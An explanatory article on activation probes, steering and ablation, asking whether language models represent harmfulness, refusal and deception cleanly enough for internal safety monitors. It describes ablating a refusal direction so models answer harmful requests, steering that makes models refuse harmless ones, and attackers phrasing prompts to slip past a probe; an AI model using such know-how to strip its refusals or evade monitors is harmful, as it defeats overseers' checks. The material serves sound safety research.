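# Whether language models represent categories of prompts cleanly enough for safety interventions that use their internals

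## Activations, probes and steering

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. As it does so, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone running the model on their own machine can record or overwrite. Some safety methods depend on this access. They start with a prompt category, a set of prompts that people have grouped under a label such as "harmful", "harmless" or "written as a test", and assume that prompts in the same category share a recognisable pattern in the activations.

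One use of such a pattern is to detect an incoming prompt's category from the activations it produces. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a detector of this kind, Latent Guard, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. It flags unsafe prompts using the activations of the model that will answer them, whereas the usual alternative is a separate model that only classifies text.

The other use is to alter the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known demonstration, in which Templeton and colleagues found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model's output shifted towards the subject of the bridge. Safety researchers do the same with patterns for behaviours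 such as refusal.

### One prompt through a transformer

*XSTest* (2023) is a test suite of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that the suite has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe contrasts. One of the safe prompts is nearly identical to "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program. Its unsafe contrast is "How can I kill a person?" A detector that relies only on the word "kill" would classify both prompts the same way and so get one of them wrong.

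The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This prompt comes to about eight, one for each word and one for the question mark. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is fixed for each model: 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so for every token

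h(layer l) = h(layer l − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

The running sum h is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, while the stream itself does no processing. A layer's result stays there unless a later layer removes it. This makes the stream convenient to study, and most methods in this field use it. Below, "activation" means the residual-stream vector for one token after one layer.

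In these models, attention runs backwards, so each token's vector can only take in information from itself and earlier tokens. The activations for "How do I kill a" are therefore identical at every layer in "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" They first differ at "Python" and "person", which is why detectors take their activations from the end of the prompt.

"The end" is ambiguous because the software wraps the question in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn starts and stops. Llama 2's template, for instance, puts one marker before the instruction and another after it. "The end" could therefore mean the last token of the instruction, which is the question mark, or the last token of the template, which completes the closing marker. Attention can bring information from the whole question to either position. But the reply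 starts right after the closing marker, so the activation there feeds directly into the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry". Zhao and colleagues compare the two positions, whereas the earlier work on refusal that they cite looked only at the end of the template.

Tsatsos instead leaves out the template and averages the activations over the last eight tokens, which cover nearly all of the Python prompt. He tries every layer on the training prompts and keeps the best one. Because of choices like these, two papers that both report on "the harmfulness direction" may have measured different vectors, though none of the choices is wrong.

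### Directions, probes, steering and ablation

Two coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic. Take some invented numbers: at a chosen layer and token, two harmful prompts have activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two harmless prompts have (0, 1) and (2, 1). The harmful pair averages (4, 5) and the harmless pair (1, 1). The simplest way to get a direction for a category is to subtract one average from the other:

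r = mean(A) − mean(B) = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4).

This is the difference of means. Dividing it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives a vector of length one that points the same way, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

A linear probe turns an activation x into a single score,

w·x + b,

where w is a vector of weights, b is a fixed offset, and the dot product w·x means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. Set w to r̂, and set b to −3.9 so that the point halfway between the two averages scores zero. Now suppose the Python prompt has activation (3, 2). Its score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 − 3.9 = −0.5, which puts it on the harmless side, narrowly. If "How do I kill a person?" sits at (4, 4), it scores 1.7.

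Researchers often fit w instead of computing it from the averages. Logistic regression, the method Tsatsos uses, searches for the weights and offset that best separate the labelled examples, and the resulting w may point in a different direction from r. Either way, the probe ignores most of the activation, because its score changes only with movement along w. The activations (3, 2) and (7, −1) are far apart, but both score −0.5.

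Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is running:

x → x + αr.

With α = 0.5, the Python prompt moves from (3, 2) to (4.5, 4) and its probe score rises from −0.5 to 2.0, so the probe would classify it as harmful. A negative α pushes the other way. Whether the model's answer changes depends on what the later layers do with that direction. Plain steering applies the same push to every prompt, while conditional steering applies it only when the activations match a chosen category. Comparing values of α across papers takes some care. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, scales r to length one before adding it, so the push that takes α = 0.5 in this example would take α = 2.5 there.

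Ablation removes the direction instead of adding to it:

x → x − (r̂·x)r̂.

For the Python prompt, r̂·x is 3.4, so ablation gives (3, 2) − 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, −0.72). The activation for the prompt about killing a person becomes (0.64, −0.48). Both get the same score, −3.9, as any ablated activation would, so the probe can no longer distinguish them.

At −3.9, both ablated prompts are further out than the average harmless prompt, which is at (1, 1) and scores −2.5. We can't tell what is normal there from either harmless example alone. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that ablation erases the linear information along r but doesn't guarantee that the new activation lies anywhere meaningful for the model. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, ablation produced nonsense text.

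### Thresholds, false positives and AUC

A probe gives each prompt a score, and the detector flags prompts that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose three harmful prompts score 2.1, 1.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.9, −0.5, −1.2 and −2.0. With a threshold of 0, the detector flags all three harmful prompts and one of the four harmless ones, so its false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts it flags) is 25%. Raising the threshold to 1 lowers that rate to zero, but the detector then misses the harmful prompt that scored 0.4.

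Since every threshold gives a different trade-off, papers usually report a number that does not depend on one. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being the share of harmful prompts caught, plotted against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves.)

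AUC measures only ranking, so a detector with a high AUC can still fail in use. Suppose a new batch of prompts, in a different style, has the same seven scores with 1 added to each. The AUC is still 0.92, but at the old threshold of 0 the detector now flags two of the four harmless prompts, doubling its false-positive rate to 50%. Even a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless prompts. AUC also counts performance at thresholds that nobody would choose because they flag far too many prompts.

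### Why expect a category to be a direction?

This arithmetic would be of little use if categories were scattered through activation space in a tangled shape. People expected otherwise because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes high-level concepts as directions. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that read and edit activations, treats the hypothesis as the foundation of these methods. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out that people meant at least three things by it: that word pairs like "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman", all differ by roughly the same vector; that a linear probe can measure the concept; or that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves others alone. They proved that, at a model's final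 layer, a suitable definition of angle connects these three meanings.

Their experiments used LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, mostly grammatical or semantic relations between words. The word pairs lined up along a common direction for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. They also steered the model by adding multiples of the male-to-female vector. After the text "Long live the", a small multiple changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen", and a larger one pushed "king" out of the top five. The relative probability of "king" and capitalised "King" stayed the same, as one would want from a clean direction.

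Another argument for linear representation, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), is based on how networks are built. Most of a network's computation consists of linear operations. If a layer stores a feature (any property of the input that the network tracks) as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step. A feature stored in a more complicated shape would take several layers to recover, so training plausibly favours linear storage.

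That makes it likely that some concepts are directions, but it doesn't show that any particular concept is one. Lee and colleagues separate a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, since the days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be called an exception. They propose making the claim about one feature at a time, for a specific model, layer and dataset. The layer matters because the proofs by Park and colleagues cover only the final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and there is no settled explanation for this difference.

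The choice of label matters as much. In one of the survey's examples, Nanda and colleagues probed a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The activations encoded the board under a different description from the one people had tried first. People also chose the label "harmful", and a model might divide prompts by a related but different distinction.

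According to the superposition hypothesis, a language model with a few thousand dimensions could represent many more features than that by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Only n directions can be exactly at right angles in n dimensions, but the number that fit grows exponentially with n if the angles can be slightly off. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. They caution that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A theoretical paper, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), finds that exponentially many features can fit even when later layers must be able to read each one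 linearly.

Packing features this way causes interference. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its neighbours, as if they were faintly active. Interference is weaker in large models, which have far more dimensions, but a probe for one concept still picks up traces of others, and steering along one direction slightly changes neighbouring features. Sparse autoencoders are networks meant to undo the packing by rewriting an activation as a short list of features from a large dictionary.

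High-dimensional space also makes it easy to over-interpret the angle between two directions. Researchers usually measure this angle with cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length one. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a couple of hundredths of zero. Lee and colleagues note that this weakens one of the results from Park and colleagues, that concepts which vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles, because random vectors very nearly are too. A cosine near zero between two safety directions is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the concepts as separate. In a space that size, however, a cosine of 0.3 is far too large to be chance.

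## What a clean representation would have to provide

Safety methods that read or change a model's activations need more than a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The argument for these methods has five premises, and evidence for one premise is easy to mistake for evidence for all five.

### Five conditions

Take harmful requests as the category. A safety method that relies on the model's internals needs the following to be true:

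1. The activations separate harmful prompts from other prompts.
2. The separation holds on new prompts.
3. It follows harm itself, and not some wording, format or topic that goes with harm.
4. The model uses what the probe reads, so changing it changes the model's behaviour.
5. Changing it leaves other behaviour alone.

A linear probe can separate the prompts it was fitted on even when their labels are meaningless. Suppose a developer labels 300 prompts by coin toss and fits a probe to their activations, which have 4,096 dimensions. The probe will almost certainly classify all 300 correctly, because when there are more dimensions than prompts, some direction nearly always fits any labelling. It will do no better than chance on another 300 prompts labelled the same way.

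A probe that works on new prompts may still be detecting the wrong thing. Suppose every harmful prompt in a dataset is a command, such as "Write a phishing email", and every harmless one is a question. A probe that responds to question marks will do well on thousands of new prompts from the same source, then miss "Could you write me a phishing email?" To expose the fault, the developer needs to test harmful questions and harmless commands. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and text, formalises a test like this. One of its examples is a probe for the height of the object that the robot has to pick up. If the instruction changes from "pick up the red mug" to "pick up the blue bowl", a sound probe should switch to the height of the bowl, while one that had only learned to track red mugs would not.

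Even if a probe tracks harm through every rewording, the model's refusals might depend on something else, such as the number of alarming words in the prompt. Ablating the harm direction would then change the probe's score but not the refusals.

Suppose ablating a direction stops the model from refusing. If the same direction also contributes to the warnings in medical answers, the model may stop mentioning that two drugs interact. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some side effects of this kind are unavoidable, for the same geometric reason that packed features interfere with each other, but it doesn't settle how large they are.

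A detector needs only the first three conditions. If the model ignores the harm direction when it writes its reply, a probe on that direction can still raise the alarm. (There is one reason for a monitor to care about use anyway. An attacker might find a phrasing that hides a request from the probe, and if the model needs the same information to carry out the request, hiding it could spoil the answer too. That is a plausible argument, not a measured result.)

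Steering needs all five, even plain steering, which never has to decide whether a prompt is harmful. The steering direction comes from the same labelled prompts that a probe would learn from. If the harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly in grammar, the developer will steer the model's representation of grammar instead of harmfulness.

### Where the label comes from

People use the word "category" for several different things, and some of them give a probe much less to work with than others.

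The content of a prompt is sometimes enough to determine its label. For example, "How can I kill a person?" is a harmful request no matter who sends it. In such cases the model has all the relevant information, so if probes can't find the category, either the model hasn't represented it or the probes aren't good enough.

A prompt often doesn't reveal the user's intent. A parent and a poisoner can both type "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" The same tokens produce the same activations at every layer, so no probe can distinguish the two users from that prompt alone. Earlier messages might help, but only if they reveal the user's intent, which a careful poisoner will hide.

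The same difficulty arises in telling tests from real use, because the difference depends on who sent the prompt and why. If an evaluator copies a real user's message word for word, a probe cannot distinguish the copy from the original by their activations. At best, it can detect signs that tests tend to contain, such as an implausibly neat scenario.

Context stated in the prompt can change the activations of every later token. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, relied on this to train probes for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote pairs of transcripts in which the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) told the model to be either honest or deceptive. The assistant then began to state a true fact in the same words in both versions, and the probes used only the activations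 on those words. On a small test set of 54 examples with the same design, four of the five probes had an AUC above 0.95. On 742 role-play examples, where the scenario stayed fixed and the answer was either honest or a lie, the best probe reached only 0.706. Both test sets use the label "deception", but it depends on the context in the first set and on the content of the answer in the second. Model size may explain part of the drop, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.964 on the same role-play examples.

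The model's own response can also define a category, such as "prompts this model refuses". There is good reason to expect a pattern in the activations for such a category, because the model computes the first word of its reply from them. But the category is specific to one model, since another may answer the same prompts. The label can also be fuzzy, because a model that picks its words with some randomness may refuse the same prompt only six times in ten. And even a perfect probe for upcoming refusals will miss a harmful request that the model is about to answer by mistake, which is when a monitor is most useful.

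In all four cases, a person chose the label, and it may fit the model no better than "black" and "white" fitted the Othello model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, lists this among the method's built-in limits, because researchers must choose a property in advance and so mostly find properties they already had in mind.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give an example of a mismatch. They asked three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters 4,000 factual questions, and steered the models towards saying that they didn't know. Where a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points. Where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, the share rose by only 2 to 5 points. A grader would mark both groups of answers wrong, but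 the same intervention affected them very differently.

### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the way researchers build probes. They train the model, freeze it, and then train a separate classifier on its activations, a step that doesn't involve the model's output. In experiments that Belinkov describes, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which some property of the sentence was the same in every example, and so was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' activations.

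The probe may also be doing more of the work than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising which word had which tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

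selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. This is a good argument for linear probes, although even the linear probe memorised a lot.

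*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language for a fair comparison. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution to that task is a lookup table. Belinkov adds that it isn't clear how to apply control tasks to labels for whole sentences, and "harmful" is such a label.

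Later work has adapted it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To check for this, one control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUC exceeded that of the shuffled-label control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For harmful prompts, the equivalent of the first control would give all prompts from a source dataset the same random label, so a probe that did well on those labels would be recognising datasets.

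A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the category it was trained to detect. One that responds to the word "kill" will do well on real labels and badly on random ones, but it will still flag the user who wants to kill a Python process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far, at least for prompt categories, when it takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property in question. Testing a probe on random labels can reveal memorising, but it can't show whether the probe relies on a shortcut or whether the model uses what the probe found.

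To find that out, researchers have to intervene. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from the final activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how well it still predicted words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until no probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

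A probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. When Elazar and colleagues removed that information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe identified fine-grained part of speech with similar accuracy, 89.5%, but removing that information cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Some of that drop came from removing so many directions, 585 of BERT's 768, since removing 585 random directions also lowered accuracy to 56.5%. The rest was specific to part of speech. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much BERT's accuracy depended on the property, though six is a small sample.

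The phrase result has two qualifications. Earlier layers may have already used the information before it reached the end of the network. And when BERT had to predict a hidden word, as it was trained to do, removing the same property did lower its accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Other experiments have used probes more successfully. Belinkov describes one in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations and improved its performance on sentences that tested subject-verb agreement.

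In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took an existing probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would have produced fewer than one. Ablating 16 of the shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. The order was the same on statements they had not used for the rankings, but the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

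The prompts in this experiment told the model to answer deceptively, and ablation did not make it more honest. Of 90 flipped answers in one batch, 86 went from "True" to "False", regardless of the facts. So an intervention can change the output without having the effect that the label suggests.

The choice of behaviour to measure also matters. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction for high-stakes situations. They measured the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a conversation was high-stakes, and had another language model rate the text it wrote from 1 to 10. On real conversations, the strongest push moved the yes-or-no judgement by more than the full natural gap between low-stakes and high-stakes examples, but the rating of the model's text rose only from 1.7 to 2.4. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), one push raised the rating from about 1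 to 9.4, as intended, but the coherence of the replies fell to 4.2 out of 10, from 9.2 at half the strength. Bajwa and Poesio did not check the rater against human judgement, and each score averages only 24 replies, so the figures are rough.

Even when the model does use a category, the direction that best detects it may work poorly for steering. Suppose the averages for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 1 on each of two coordinates, so the difference of means is (1, 1). Within each group, the coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance, so it gives the noisy first coordinate a weight of only 1/9 and the second a weight of 4. Steering along (1/9, 4) would barely change the first coordinate, even though the group averages differ equally on both.

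Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these extremes. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each push so that it disturbed the model's next-word predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Bajwa and Poesio found a similar split for deception and high-stakes situations but the reverse for sycophancy, perhaps because of how the sycophancy examples were built. Measuring the disturbance on neutral text is also one of the few direct tests of the fifth condition, that other behaviour stays the same. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that this test is partial, because two pushes that disturb Wikipedia sentences equally may not do equal damage to medical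 advice or code.

### How far apart is far enough?

So far, "separate" has been a yes-or-no matter, but two groups of prompts can be more or less separate. A common measure is the discriminability index, d′ ("d-prime"), which Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, defines as

d′ = |mean(A) − mean(B)| / √(½(variance(A) + variance(B))),

where A and B are the probe's scores for the two groups. If both groups have the same spread, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations.

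The value of d′ depends on the direction along which it is measured as well as on the category. In the example with spreads of 3 and 0.5, the two groups have a d′ of 0.66 along the difference of means but 2.0 along the best probe. A low d′ along one direction therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't represent the category. Braun found that behaviours with a higher d′ along the steering direction were easier to steer reliably, though Gao and colleagues cite later work in which separability did not always predict steering.

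Suppose that a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and that the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and d′ for harmful ones. The AUC is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33.

A small difference in AUC can correspond to a large difference in how many harmful prompts a detector catches. At d′ = 2, the AUC is 0.92, but the average harmful prompt scores 2, which is below the threshold, and the detector catches only 37% of harmful prompts. At d′ = 4, the AUC is 0.998 and the detector catches 95%.

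If harmful prompts are rare, even the better detector can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. The table shows the results for a million prompts at d′ = 4, with the threshold still set for a 1% false-positive rate.

| Harmful prompts per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of flagged prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | about 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
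| 100,000 | about 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The probe and the threshold are the same in every row. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful, a reviewer would have to read more than a hundred flagged prompts to find each harmful one. Raising the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.01% would cut the false alarms to about 100, but the detector would catch only 61 of the 100 harmful prompts. To catch 95 at that false-positive rate, it would need a d′ of about 5.4.

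These figures also assume that the scores do not shift after the developer chooses the threshold. Suppose a new style of prompt raises every score, harmful and harmless, by one standard deviation. The AUC again stays the same, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold rises from 1% to about 9%, or from 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless prompts to about 92,000. If the scores fall by one standard deviation instead, the false alarms almost disappear, but the detector with d′ = 4 catches 75% of harmful prompts instead of 95%, and the one with d′ = 2 catches 9%.

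New data can shift the scores and bring the groups closer together at the same time. Bajwa and Poesio's probes for high-stakes situations had AUCs between 0.89 and 0.996 on held-out prompts from their own artificial dataset, and between 0.69 and 0.77 on real conversations. They chose AUC partly because no single threshold was comparable between the two kinds of data. AUC makes sense for comparing probes, but anyone who deploys one still has to pick a threshold.

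How clean a representation must be depends on how rare the category is and on what happens to a flagged prompt. If the detector only passes suspicious prompts to a slower, more careful classifier, 10,000 false alarms in a million prompts may be acceptable, because the second classifier reads only 1% of the traffic. That many false alarms are a serious problem if the detector blocks the prompt or suspends the user. With conditional steering, each false alarm alters the answer to a harmless prompt, and how much this matters depends on what else the steering disturbs. Plain steering has no threshold to set, but it alters the processing of all million prompts, nearly all of them harmless.

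## Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

The strongest evidence that models represent a category of prompts cleanly enough for safety interventions comes from harmful requests. This research began with refusal, which is easier to study than harm because anyone can see from the output whether a model has refused.

### One direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer, for each template token after the instruction. They tested these candidate directions on a small set of held-out prompts and, for each model, kept one that strongly affected refusals and had little effect on anything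 else.

They then tested this direction on new prompts. Ablating it largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they normally refuse. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous. These results show that the models need this direction to refuse and that adding it is enough to cause refusal, neither of which a probe could have shown.

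The side effects were small. On standard tests of knowledge, science and school mathematics, nearly all the ablated models scored within the margin of error of the originals. But accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Its questions cover topics such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss.

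One direction is enough to control refusal, but other components also contribute, so the word "single" in the title needs some qualification. After this direction was ablated, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in another test set without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% with it, so something besides this direction can keep the model from complying. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found that each had its own direction. Steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, but ablation left other components of refusal in place.

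It's also unclear what the direction represents. The models refused almost all the harmful prompts and answered almost all the harmless ones, so the difference of means could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Telling these apart requires harmful prompts that the models answer or harmless prompts that they refuse.

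### Prompts on which harm and refusal disagree

Models sometimes answer harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones that contain an alarming word. Zhao and colleagues collected prompts of both kinds for three chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Llama 3, for instance, refused a harmless request to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

Refusals depend partly on the chat template. Leaving out the template tokens after the instruction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3, and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2, even though the prompts still contained the whole request. The models may have refused less often just because the input was unlike anything in their chat training. But the drop would also make sense if the activations already carry information about harm at the end of the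 instruction, and the decision to refuse forms over the template tokens.

To test that idea, they compared activations at the two positions. At each layer and position, they averaged the activations of harmful prompts that the model refused, and separately those of harmless prompts that it answered. They then scored any other activation h by

s(h) = cos(h, refused-harmful average) − cos(h, answered-harmless average).

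A positive score means that h points more toward the refused harmful prompts. The table shows the average score for each of the two awkward groups.

| Prompts | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

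The activations group prompts mainly by harm at the end of the instruction and mainly by refusal at the end of the template. The grouping by harm held across the layers of all three models, while the grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens just before the end of the instruction and the template tokens between the two positions, but only the last token of the instruction sorted both groups by harm in every model.

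These are averages over groups, and individual prompts separate less cleanly. On Llama 2, the harmless prompts that the model refused had clearly negative harm scores, but many, not all, of the harmful prompts that it answered had positive scores.

The score is also rough. Cosine ignores length, so zero is not a natural threshold. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the harmful average was (4, 5), the harmless average was (1, 1) and "How can I kill a person?" was at (4, 4). The prompt is much closer to the harmful average but points in exactly the same direction as the harmless one, so s is −0.006 and the prompt counts as harmless. Zhao and colleagues use zero as their threshold, but note that the best value may differ because the clusters are probably fuzzy and overlapping.

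The models refuse almost everything in two of the harmful datasets, so many of the harmful prompts they answer had to come from a third, Sorry-Bench. For the measurements at the end of the instruction, more could come from the first two datasets, because prompts that the model answers when the template tokens are missing also counted. The two columns of the table therefore don't compare quite the same prompts, and a prompt's source may have some influence on which average it resembles.

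Even so, the result means that a detector may measure the model's decision to refuse instead of the prompt's harmfulness if it uses a direction computed from refused and answered prompts, or from activations at the end of the template. Ordinary test data won't reveal this error, because the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts in it and answers nearly all the harmless ones.

### The reply inversion task

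Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the template. Steering along either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective.

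The harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of only about 0.1 on Llama 2, but the angle is poor evidence that they do different things. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that activations at the end of the template vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions needn't be nearly at right angles, as random directions in thousands of dimensions usually are. In OLMo-3-7B, two unrelated directions at that position could have a cosine of about 0.4 by chance. The angle also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the harmfulness and refusal directions closely aligned around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and nearly at right angles in the late layers.

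Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a model that judges a request to be harmful has to say something agreeable:

1. Take a harmless instruction, such as one asking how to kill the lights in a room.
2. Add a question after it: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" Tell the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Without steering, it should reply "No".
3. Steer along the harmfulness direction. If this direction represents harm, the reply should change to "Certainly".
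4. Steer along the refusal direction instead. If this direction only pushes the model towards refusing, the reply should stay "No", since that is how a refusal would sound.

Qwen2 behaved as predicted. With harmful instructions, its unsteered reply was "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 gave similar results with a reworded question. The wording had to vary between models because they sometimes responded to the original instruction instead of the question.

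The comparison has one weakness, which Zhao and colleagues describe in an appendix. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to every token, including the template. Either the direction or the location of the push could therefore have contributed to the opposite replies. They had also tried the refusal direction on the earlier tokens alone, where it did almost nothing. Pushing on the same tokens therefore changes the model's judgement with the harmfulness direction but not with the refusal direction. This finding is more modest than opposite replies but harder to explain away, and it still separates the two directions.

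The task measures how the model answers questions about harm. It doesn't test whether the model's refusals depend on the same information.

### From harm to refusal

The uneven steering results suggest that a model's representation of harm contributes to refusal but doesn't fully determine it. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) supports this. Strengthening a direction for harm recognition led a model to interpret ambiguous prompts as more sinister. But without the attention heads that carry the refusal signal, even strengthening that direction greatly produced no refusals.

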